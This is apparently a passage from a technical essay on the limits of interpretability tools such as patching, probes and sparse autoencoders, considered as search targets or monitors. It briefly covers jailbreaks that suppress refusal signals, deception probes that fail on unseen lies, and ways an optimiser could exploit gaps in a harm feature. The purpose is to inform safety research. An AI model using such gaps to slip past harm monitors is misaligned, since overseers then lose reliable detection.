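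Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda (2023) described this effect in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and called it an interpretability illusion. The direction combines a component that varies with the input but has no effect, and a component that has an effect but doesn't normally vary. Patching uses the variation in the first to activate the second. They found the illusion in GPT-2 small, an early language model, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and in models that recall facts. They did not conclude that patching along directions is useless. They gave an example from the same sentence task of a direction that held up, in a part of the model where earlier work had already traced how it solves the task.

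The toy direction would also pass a reading test, because the first two hidden numbers always add up to x, so a probe on their sum reads x perfectly. A researcher with flawless probe and patching results could reasonably think she had found what the network uses. If she then made that sum the target of a search, any unusual input that activated the second hidden number would raise the score without raising x.

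Splitting the direction into its components shows the problem in the toy network. Patching only the first hidden number does nothing, and neither does patching only the second, because that number is 0 in both runs. Makelov and colleagues used a similar check on real models. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2024) disputed their interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They showed that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, so the check can reject good explanations. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

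Both papers give reason for caution when choosing a target. Makelov and colleagues argue that a successful patch can come from a pathway the model doesn't use, but Wu and colleagues argue that the obvious way to rule this out sometimes discards the direction one wants. A researcher would at least want to know that each component of the direction varies in ordinary runs and that later layers respond to that variation.

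### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests pick out a single explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to search the possible explanations systematically. One function was "exactly one of A and B is true". A network could compute this by working out "A or B" and then excluding "both", or by working out "A without B" and "B without A" and accepting either. The two procedures give the same answer in all four possible cases but use different intermediate steps.

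Méloux and colleagues found that different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that a single part could have several valid interpretations. When they swapped activations between runs, different procedures could also fit one network equally well. This ambiguity may not matter in many uses of interpretability, and they discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique if it predicts a network's behaviour and lets people control it. The ambiguity matters more for a search target. For example, an intermediate step that represents "A or B" and one that represents "A without B" disagree when A and B are both true, so a search would treat that case differently depending on which explanation researchers had accepted.

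The tests in that study belong to a framework called causal abstraction. Under this framework, a network implements a procedure if every variable in the procedure corresponds to some part of the activations, and changing that part alters the output just as changing the variable would. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that if any correspondence is allowed, however complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions every network implements every procedure. They also matched language models with random weights to a procedure for the sentences about Mary and John. The match was perfect in tests that swapped activations, even though the models could not do the task.

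A sufficiently flexible correspondence can pass for much the same reason that the neural-network probe could memorise random parts of speech. As long as different inputs produce different activations, the correspondence can work out the input and carry out the procedure itself. The obvious remedy is to allow only simple correspondences, such as directions, but this assumes that networks represent concepts as directions, which is part of what researchers want to find out. If a simple correspondence passes on a trained network and fails on a random one, that is still evidence that training produced the structure, though other structures might also pass.

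### Telling harmfulness from refusal

The refusal direction found by Arditi and colleagues could plausibly represent either the harmfulness of a request or the model's refusal of it. Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so ordinary examples can't distinguish the two concepts. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Jiachen Zhao and colleagues, 2025) separated them by adding harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused.

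Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the end of the user's instruction and at the end of the fixed text that follows it, just before the model replies. The exceptions were harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused. At the end of the instruction, these tended to group with requests that were equally harmful, regardless of the model's response. Just before the reply, they tended to group with requests that received the same response. The researchers built a harmfulness direction from the earlier activations and a refusal direction from the later ones.

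Steering showed that the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects. Pushing a harmless instruction along the harmfulness direction could make the model treat it as harmful when asked about it. Pushing along the refusal direction tended to make the model refuse, but generally did not reverse its assessment of harm. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on its harmfulness signal.

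Comparing the effects of two directions gives better evidence than any single steering result. If steering along one direction increases refusals but leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged, that direction seems more likely to represent "refuse" than "harmful". But the assessment may be hard to shift, so that no steering of that strength would have changed it. Finding a second direction that does change the assessment makes this explanation much less likely.

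Psychologists who study brain injuries call it a double dissociation when one injury damages speech but not memory and another damages memory but not speech. If every injury that damaged memory also damaged speech, speech might just be the more fragile of two abilities that share the same machinery. Zhao and colleagues found most of this pattern for harmfulness and refusal. A model that represents a request as harmful will normally refuse it, so we should expect steering toward harmfulness to raise refusals too. The evidence that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it comes largely from jailbreaks and other exceptions.

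Palit and colleagues tested a double dissociation directly by ablation, between a concept's score on a probe and the next word the model produces. A model can register that a quotation in a harassment report is toxic and still continue the report neutrally. They traced which dictionary features contributed to the probe's score and which contributed to the next word, then removed those that appeared in only one of the two groups. For toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the results were:

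| Features removed | Toxicity score | Cases in which the next word changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% |
| Those contributing only to the toxicity score | 41.3 | 0% |
| Those contributing only to the next word | 101.8 | 100% |

The separation was very clean for toxicity, partly because the researchers chose features that contributed to only one of the two outcomes. It was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the features specific to the probe lowered the score by less than a third and changed the next word in a quarter of cases. In a small Llama model, the same step left the truthfulness score unchanged. The toxicity result also bears on whether the model uses the concept, because a probe's score could fall by 60 per cent without changing the next word, though later words might still have changed.

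Nobody seems to have done this for two close rivals among values. For "what the user intends" and "what the user will approve of", researchers would need a direction for each and a task in which they lead to different results. When a model plans the homeowner's new kitchen, steering toward approval should improve the tiles and leave the dangerous wiring alone. Steering toward intention should get the wiring repaired even if she will never see it. If both directions improved only the tiles, the researchers would have found approval twice. (Cho and colleagues had a version of the easier half when they reversed a morality direction and improved a model's judgements of price and grammar.)

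### Beyond the cases researchers tried

All these tests rely on samples, so the limits of random testing apply to them too. If patching a direction has the predicted effect in each of 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of runs, the ε/q bound gives no guarantee beyond about 8.4 bits of selection, roughly equivalent to picking the best of 330 plans. Published experiments often use fewer cases, and they seldom draw them at random from the plans an AI would consider.

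Patching is especially limited in this respect because it only moves activations between runs that researchers have already chosen. Steering can push a direction to extreme values, but it holds the input fixed. A search, by contrast, varies the input in any way that raises the score, including ways unrelated to the concept.

The separation of harmfulness from refusal held up under the study's jailbreaks, which people had designed to defeat the model's safeguards. But those people wanted the model to comply, and had no reason to care whether the harmfulness score stayed high. None of the jailbreaks had been selected for a low harmfulness score, whereas a search for plans with a low score would favour harmful plans that the direction misses as well as harmless ones.

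A much milder change can make a probe fail. In one test by Goyal and colleagues, a model gives a false answer to a user who has stated a harmful aim, when it would answer correctly in a neutral setting. Their probes for Llama and Mistral models had been nearly perfect on the lies they were trained on. On these new lies they scored 0.49 and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, even though nobody had chosen the lies to fool them.

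## Why does one concept break into several dictionary features?

Unlike most probes, dictionary learning needs no labels. It learns a list of dictionary features, and people work out what each one represents after training. If one feature corresponded exactly to "what the user intends", researchers could use it as a target. But a concept is often spread over several features, and the one that seems to match it best can miss some instances of the concept.

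### More concepts than neurons

Each neuron supplies one of the numbers in an activation. It can be hard to find a single concept by looking at one neuron because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Someone who saw only that this neuron was active couldn't tell which of these the model was reading.

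One likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three concepts. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

- trees: (1, 0)
- cars: (−0.5, 0.87)
- music: (−0.5, −0.87)

A text about trees alone has the activation (1, 0). Scoring it as in the earlier tree example gives 1 for trees and −0.5 each for cars and music. If later layers ignore negative scores, only the score for trees remains, so there is no interference. Both neurons are polysemantic, because the first neuron's value changes with all three concepts and the second's with cars and music.

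The arrangement works less well when concepts occur together. A text about trees and cars has the activation (0.5, 0.87) and scores only 0.5 for each. A text about all three has the activation (0, 0), the same as a text about none of them. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning only a few concepts are present at a time. This is a reasonable assumption for language because most texts have nothing to do with most concepts.

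Sparsity also helps a researcher work backwards from an activation to the concepts behind it. Trees and cars, each at strength 1, produce the activation (0.5, 0.87), but so do trees and cars, each at strength 2, with music at strength 1. If she assumes that few concepts are present, she should prefer the first explanation because it uses two concepts instead of three.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

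*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) sets out the method in three stages: collect activations from a model, train a sparse autoencoder on them, and interpret the features it learns. For the first stage, Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activations from a layer with 512 neurons. The autoencoder then does the following with each activation x:

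1. The encoder computes a score for every feature in the dictionary, W(x − b) + c. Each row of W holds the weights for one feature, b is a fixed offset that the encoder subtracts from every activation, and c raises or lowers each feature's score.
2. A nonlinearity, usually one called ReLU, replaces negative scores with zero. The results f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on are the strengths of the features, and most of them should be zero.
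3. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i.

Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make the following loss small, on average over all the activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

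In the two-neuron example, the three concept directions can serve as both the encoder's weights and the decoder's directions, with b and c set to zero. The encoder then turns the tree activation (1, 0) into the strengths 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly. Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries had 512 to 131,072 features for the same 512 neurons.

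Training does not label the features, so a person reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly, guesses what they have in common, and checks the guess against other texts and the words the feature makes the model more likely to produce. Language models can also do this. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe 1,000 features, then tested whether a model could predict from each description where the feature would be active.

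Reading the texts that activate a feature most strongly is a good way to learn what it responds to, but doesn't reliably show what it misses. If a feature seems to represent "harm to people" but doesn't activate on some kind of harm, the person interpreting it won't see texts about that kind of harm.

### Feature splitting

The smallest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained had one feature for base64, a code that writes any kind of data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A dictionary with 4,096 features had three for base64, and one with 16,384 had many more. They called this "feature splitting". Of the three features in the 4,096-feature dictionary, one responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third feature seemed to follow no rule until they noticed that it responded to base64 that encodes readable text. A probe would not have found this distinction, because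 the researchers had not thought to look for it.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives a more familiar example, in which a "math" feature splits into "algebra", "geometry" and so on. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model has some ideal set of very specific features, many with similar directions, and that a small dictionary summarises them. If so, dictionary size would matter less, because a small dictionary would be a coarser version of a large one. But the sparsity penalty can also produce narrow features that the model does not represent as units. Representing a red triangle with one "red triangle" feature can incur a smaller penalty than using "red" and "triangle" features, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

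The penalty can also favour broad features over narrow ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when one "fruit" feature is cheaper than separate features for apples, bananas and pears. Suppose k fruits are present at once, and each consists of a shared fruit direction of length 1 plus a part of its own, of length α, at right angles to everything else. If every active feature costs λ, separate features cost λk and rebuild the activation exactly. A single fruit feature costs λ but loses the fruits' individual parts, which adds an error of α²k. It is cheaper when

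λ > α²k / (k − 1).

With three fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. A researcher who sets λ at 0.3 should therefore prefer the dictionary with three fruit features, and one who sets it at 0.4 should prefer the dictionary with one. (This compares only the two pure options, and a trained dictionary can contain both kinds of feature.)

Splitting is a nuisance when someone wants to use a concept as a target, but it need not be a serious problem if the pieces are easy to recognise. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found that "starts with L" had split into one feature for capital L and another for lower-case l. Anyone who wanted the general concept could combine the two.

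### The missing word in "starts with S"

Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature survives and looks normal. Chanin and colleagues studied it by asking language models for the first letter of a word, a task where the right answer is always known. A model has to learn how common words are spelled, because it receives each one as a single unit. Each prompt listed a few words with their first letters, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ended with a word whose first letter the model had to supply.

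They trained a probe for each letter on the model's activations as a standard, then looked for the dictionary feature that best matched each probe. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and each had about 16,000 or 65,000 features. None of the dictionaries identified first letters as well as the probes did.

A feature in layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which falls when a feature fires on wrong words or misses right ones, was 0.81. In a sample prompt, it fired on every S word except "short", where a second feature that responded to variants of "short" fired instead. The second feature's direction was only slightly aligned with the S probe, about a fifth as much as the first feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the activation.

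Ablation confirmed that this contribution mattered. Removing the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for S as the answer far more than removing any other feature. After the researchers took the S component out of the feature's direction, removing the rest of the feature had no significant effect. The model evidently represents the fact that "short" starts with S, but in the dictionary that information is part of a feature that a person would label "short".

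To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues collected all the features that seemed to detect a given letter, including split ones. They then found the words that the probe classified correctly but all these features missed. A word counted as absorbed if one other feature was aligned with the probe and clearly had the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

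"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model dictionary it tested, including hundreds of public ones, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. Using the same approach, Bussmann and colleagues measured a rate of 0.49 for a standard dictionary with 65,536 features, about 40 of them active at a time.

The original measure probably understates the problem, because it leaves out words where the main feature fires weakly or where several features share the absorbed direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a graded measure of how much of the letter's direction comes from other features and also applies the test to families of concepts.

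### Why one active feature is cheaper than two

Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and "short" has the direction (0, 1). The word "sun" has the activation (1, 0), and the word "short" has the activation (1, 1) because it also starts with S. A sensible dictionary has one feature for each concept. For the word "short", both features have strength 1, the decoder rebuilds (1, 1) exactly, and the sparsity penalty is 2λ.

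Now change the direction of the "short" feature to (1, 1), and change the encoder's weights for the S feature from (1, 0) to (1, −1). The S feature still scores 1 on "sun", but it scores 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". The "short" feature rebuilds (1, 1) by itself at strength 1, so the penalty is only λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct every word perfectly, but the one with a gap has the lower loss. (Many autoencoders keep every direction at length 1. The "short" feature would then need a strength of 1.41, which is still less than 2.)

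Chanin and colleagues prove this for every degree of absorption between none (δ = 0) and full (δ = 1). They give the S feature the encoder weights (1, −δ) and the "short" feature the direction (δ, 1). On the word "short", the S feature has strength 1 − δ and the decoder produces

(1 − δ)(1, 0) + (δ, 1) = (1, 1),

so the reconstruction is always exact. The average penalty is λ times

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀,

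where p₁₁ is how often both concepts are present and p₁₀ is how often "starts with S" is present without "short". If these are 5 and 20 per cent, the second expression falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

The researchers also trained a small autoencoder on artificial activations with these frequencies, and it learned the absorbed version. When the concepts occurred independently, it recovered both correctly. When the specific concept occurred with the general one only 95 per cent of the time, absorption was partial, and the general feature still fired but more weakly.

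More training wouldn't solve this, because the autoencoder is correctly minimising its loss. The problem isn't specific to spelling. Every dog is an animal and every poisoning is a harm, so an autoencoder should be able to reduce its loss in the same way for any general concept that has specific kinds.

### A harm feature with gaps

Suppose researchers find a feature that seems to represent "harm to people". It fires on texts about assaults, floods and car crashes. But poisoning has its own feature, which has absorbed the harm direction, so the general feature doesn't fire on texts about poisoning. The model still represents poisoning as harmful, much as it represents "short" as starting with S.

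The researchers use the general feature in a search for ways to dispose of a factory's waste. The search discards every plan with a harm score above zero, then picks the cheapest of the rest. Suppose 10 per cent of ordinary plans harm someone, and the feature catches 95 per cent of these. It would be a useful monitor, but about 1 in 180 of the remaining plans would poison people. If the search chooses at random from the cheapest fraction of those plans, the ε/q bound gives no guarantee once that fraction is smaller than about 1 in 180, which is 7.5 bits of selection.

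The risk depends on which plans are cheap. Pouring the waste into a river costs very little, so plans that poison people may well be among the cheapest. The search has already discarded the other cheap, harmful plans, so the plan it selects is more likely to poison someone.

Testers would probably think to check poisoning, but predicting all the gaps is harder, since nothing about the word "short" makes it an obvious exception to "starts with S". Testers would have to check every kind of harm that might have its own feature.

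In the toy example, a simple way around the gap is to ignore the encoder and use the S feature's direction as a probe. Absorption changes the encoder's weights for that feature but leaves its direction at (1, 0), so "short" scores 1 again. But the encoder also separates overlapping concepts, so this probe would bring back the interference from superposition.

### Can researchers add the pieces together?

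Another repair would be to define harm as the sum of "harm to people", "poisoning" and the other relevant features. This works well for the two halves of "starts with L", since both are about the letter. Summing is harder for absorbed concepts, because the "short" feature is mostly about the word "short", and only its "starts with S" component should be included in the sum.

If s is the true direction of the concept, feature i contributes fᵢ(dᵢ · s) to it. Adding up the contributions of every feature in the dictionary gives

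f₁(d₁ · s) + f₂(d₂ · s) + … = (x̂ − b) · s.

The right-hand side is a probe along s, applied to the rebuilt activation. So if researchers know s well enough to weight all the features correctly, they already have a probe for the concept, and the dictionary adds little. Otherwise, they need another way to choose the features.

*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, chooses features one at a time for the first-letter task. It starts with the feature that best predicts the letter and adds another if that raises the F1 score by more than a set amount. Chanin and colleagues used a threshold of 0.03, which is low enough to find the second half of "starts with L" but would miss most absorbing features. If 1,000 test words start with S and three of them are forms of "short", including the "short" feature raises the share of S words detected by 0.3 percentage points. The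 procedure would stop before adding it, even if there were dozens of similar gaps.

*SAEBench* can still count what the chosen features miss, because the first-letter probes provide a reliable standard. Researchers checking a set of harm features the same way would need a probe that recognises every kind of harm, and if they had one, they would hardly need the features.

The dictionary may also lack some of the concept's pieces. Bussmann and colleagues tested a standard dictionary with about 40 features active at a time, and it accounted for 72 per cent of the variance in the activations. Much of the remaining 28 per cent may be unimportant, but if the model represents a harm only in that remainder, no combination of dictionary features can detect it.

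### Smaller dictionaries mix concepts together

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that small dictionaries cause the opposite error, which they call feature hedging. If the toy example has room for only one feature, and its direction is (1, 0), it rebuilds "sun" exactly but misses the second part of "short". With the same frequencies as before, the average squared error is 0.05. Tilting the direction to about (1, 0.24) lowers the error to 0.038, because the improvement on "short" outweighs a small new error on the other S words. When the researchers trained an autoencoder with a single feature on artificial activations, the feature did contain about a quarter as much of the specific concept as of the general one.

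A correlation between two concepts can be enough to cause hedging, even if neither is a kind of the other. If two concepts tend not to occur together, the feature for one includes a negative amount of the other. For example, if politeness is rare in texts about harm, a hedged harm feature might give lower scores to polite texts. A search that minimised this feature could then lower a harmful plan's score by making the plan more polite.

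To look for hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 features to trained dictionaries and continued the training. If the old features had been hedging, their directions should lose the parts that the new features cover. Hedging was much worse in small dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 features or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536 features, the largest size they tested.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
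|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction loss |
| Gets worse with | Larger dictionaries | Smaller dictionaries |
| Needs | A concept and a specific kind of it | Any correlation between concepts |
| Likely effect on a harm feature | Silent on some kinds of harm | Also responds to things that tend to occur with or without harm |

### Remedies and their costs

A simple remedy for absorption is to tie the weights, using the same numbers for a feature's encoder weights and its direction. This rules out the absorbed S feature in the toy example, which has encoder weights (1, −1) but direction (1, 0). Tied weights remove absorption in toy models, but it is less clear how well they would work in a real one. They also leave the encoder less able to correct for overlapping directions, so reconstruction gets worse when concepts are in superposition. *Feature Hedging* also shows that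 hedging still occurs in a tied autoencoder.

Matryoshka sparse autoencoders have been tested more thoroughly. Each one contains several dictionaries, nested like Russian dolls. In Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment, the first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the dictionaries. If a general feature is in the innermost dictionary and a specific one is only in a larger dictionary, a gap in the general feature makes the innermost reconstruction worse.

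A small model trained on children's stories illustrates the effect. A dictionary with 300 features had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000 features, "Lily" had its own feature, and the general one did not activate on it. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 features also had a separate "Lily" feature, but its general feature still activated on "Lily".

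In Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka design reduced the absorption rate from 49 to 5 per cent, and the average number of features per letter from three to one. In exchange, the dictionary explained 70 per cent of the variance instead of 72 per cent, and training took about 50 per cent longer. This seems a good trade for most uses of interpretability. But a 5 per cent absorption rate still leaves gaps that a search could find, and the test covers only letters.

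The inner dictionaries are also small, which makes them prone to hedging, so *Feature Hedging* proposes giving them less weight in the loss. Absorption subtracts some of the specific concept from the general feature's encoder weights and hedging adds some, so the right weighting can make them cancel. In a toy model with one general concept and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 for the inner dictionary gave almost perfect features. In Gemma 2 2B, giving each dictionary three quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved several test results over both the standard and the ordinary Matryoshka designs. But one set of weights can't always balance the two errors for every concept.

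*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports a further problem, which it calls soft absorption. Even when the general and specific features are both active, the general one tends to be weaker when the specific one is stronger. Matryoshka designs remain susceptible to this. It would matter little for checking whether the harm feature is active, but a search that minimised the feature's strength might select a plan that is clearly a poisoning over one that is only partly about poison.

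## Do dictionary features belong to the model or to the method that found them?

If a dictionary feature reflects how a model represents a concept, a second team that repeats the work should find it too. Splitting and absorption show that features change with the dictionary's size and sparsity, which researchers choose. Training an autoencoder also starts from random numbers set by a seed. Nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another, so a feature that appears with one seed but not another is hard to attribute to the model.

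### Two dictionaries that differ only in their seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders, each with about 131,000 features, on the same part of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The autoencoders differed only in their random seeds, yet they shared only about 30 per cent of their features.

Features come in no particular order, so the researchers had to pair each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other. They chose the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They did this once for the encoder weights and once for the features' directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

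This is a lenient standard for a search target, because two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart. If activations varied equally in every direction and followed bell curves, scores on the two features would correlate at 0.7. A search that chose from the top 1 per cent of plans on one feature would get plans averaging about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean on that feature, but only 1.9 on the other. So even features that count as the same could give a search noticeably different goals.

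In a much smaller model, Pythia 160M, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features each shared 42 per cent of them. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more, and about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. Overlap was also higher for autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty than for the newer kind that keeps a fixed number of features active.

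The unshared features often looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.87 out of 1 on a test of how well it predicted the feature's activity. The feature's closest match in the other dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Someone who trained only the first dictionary would have no reason to suspect that the citation feature depended on the seed.

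Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, the public collection Chanin and colleagues used to study absorption, started from the same seed. The dictionaries are therefore not independent, so finding a feature in several of them is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Features made of other features

Another hope was that a large enough dictionary would produce the right list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a list of features canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is left out) and atomic (no feature can be divided into smaller ones).

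To test completeness, researchers added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. If a feature improved the reconstruction of GPT-2's activations, the smaller dictionary had been missing something. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already covered the same information, which was now counted twice. In a dictionary with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Features like these tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. The same thing happened with larger dictionaries.

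To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features, treating each direction as if it were an activation. It rebuilt each direction from about four pieces, drawn from a set of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein split into pieces for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. One for the Android operating system included a piece for Californian cities. The pieces closely resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary with about 2,300 features, so the large dictionary had apparently combined features that a smaller one kept separate.

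The pieces accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so the Einstein feature may also contain something they don't capture. Still, neither dictionary has a better claim to be right. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and picking whichever suits the task. This is reasonable for a monitor, since researchers can measure how often each version catches what they are looking for. It is less helpful for a search target. One dictionary might have a single feature for "what the user intends", and another might have separate features for requests, wishes and plans. Both could fit the ordinary cases, so researchers would have to choose between them using cases that nobody has tested.

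### Which features come back?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more encouraging answer in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. For every feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other dictionaries.

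This result is compatible with the 30 per cent for Llama, because the model and dictionaries were smaller and the test compared only directions, without the encoder weights. Features varied widely around the average. About half were stable, meaning they came back in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about a tenth were unstable, coming back in at most 5 per cent. These proportions also varied a lot between models. Less than 1 per cent of features were unstable in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, but 47 per cent were in one layer of Pythia 160M with a dictionary of 65,536 features. Longer training helped only up to a point, and in the main GPT-2 setting about 8 per cent of features were still unstable after ten times the usual amount of data.

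Stable features more often represented phrases or meanings, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Unstable features tended to respond to spelling patterns, such as "Tro" at the start of a word. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable features from the reconstruction and compared this with removing four times as many unstable features, because those fire less often. Removing the stable features did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions of the next word.

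In a control experiment, dictionaries trained on the activations of an untrained GPT-2 with random weights had few stable features, though the automatic descriptions of their features could still score well. This suggests that stable features reflect something the model learned in training, and that a plausible description is not enough to show this.

For a search target, though, stability is only a minimum requirement. All 96 autoencoders minimised the same loss, so if absorption lowers that loss, a feature for harm could reappear in all of them and fail to fire on poisoning every time. The unstable features may also matter more to a search than these results suggest, because the researchers measured their contribution on ordinary text, where a feature that fires on one word in 500 can't have much effect on the average.

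### Why a subspace may be easier to identify

When an unstable feature doesn't reappear in another dictionary, the model may still contain what the feature described. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of one dictionary, taken together, span much the same subspace of activation space as those of another. The subspace spanned by a set of directions is every point that can be reached by adding multiples of them. For example, two directions that don't lie on the same line span a plane.

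Suppose a network represents the wind in a weather report as a point in a plane, and a particular wind has the activation (3, 4). One dictionary might have features for east, (1, 0), and north, (0, 1), which rebuild this wind exactly with strengths of 3 and 4. Another might have the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), which rebuild it exactly with strengths of 5 and 0. The second dictionary is sparser for this wind, but the first is sparser for a wind that blows due east. (Real dictionaries would need more features to cover every wind, because strengths can't be negative.)

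If the model treats all wind directions alike, neither pair of features is the correct one, and the random seed may determine which pair an autoencoder learns. But both pairs span the same plane, so a team that reported the plane could expect others to find it, even if they never found the same two features.

Gerasimov and colleagues checked that this could happen using artificial 32-dimensional activations built from 100 known features. Of these features, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The directions they learned for the other 20 reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time, although the subspaces those directions spanned were more similar than chance would explain. They do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

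A subspace can't serve as a search target by itself, because a search needs a single score for each plan and even a two-dimensional subspace gives two numbers. Researchers could get a single score by measuring how far a plan's activation extends into the subspace, but this would treat opposite directions as equally good. If kindness and cruelty were opposites within the subspace, a search could maximise the score with either. Someone would still have to use labelled examples to choose a direction.

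Identifying the subspace first would make that choice easier. Within a plane, only an angle is left to choose, so a probe needs fewer labels and is less likely to pick up an irrelevant cue. Yoo and Skapars had some success restricting their deception probes to 8 to 15 directions. But the subspaces in GPT-2 are much larger. The unstable features effectively occupied about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions (the stable ones occupied about 620), so knowing their subspace rules out fairly little.

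Combining several dictionaries can also make features more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable features. The method requires several training runs instead of one, which seems justified for something as consequential as a search target.

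### Autoencoders with random parts

Researchers usually judge dictionaries by how well they reconstruct activations and how useful their features are. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good scores show that an autoencoder has found the right features.

The researchers began with artificial activations, built from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were common and others extremely rare, as seems to be the case in real models. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features. All four designs they tested explained about 71 per cent of the variance, which would normally be considered a fairly good reconstruction. But three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and the best recovered 43 per cent. The autoencoders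 found the most common directions and missed almost all the rare ones.

The true directions in a real model are unknown, so for Gemma 2 2B the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose training they had deliberately restricted. There were three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, every feature keeps a random direction, and training can change only when the feature fires.
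- With a frozen encoder, random weights largely determine when each feature fires, and training can change its threshold and direction.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, training can change both, but each direction must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

They scored each version on several standard tests. For sparse probing, they found the one feature that best separated examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other examples, and measured how accurately it classified new ones. For causal editing, they swapped feature strengths between two subjects to change one fact and leave others alone. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. One design, with 160 features active at a time, gave these results:

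| | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
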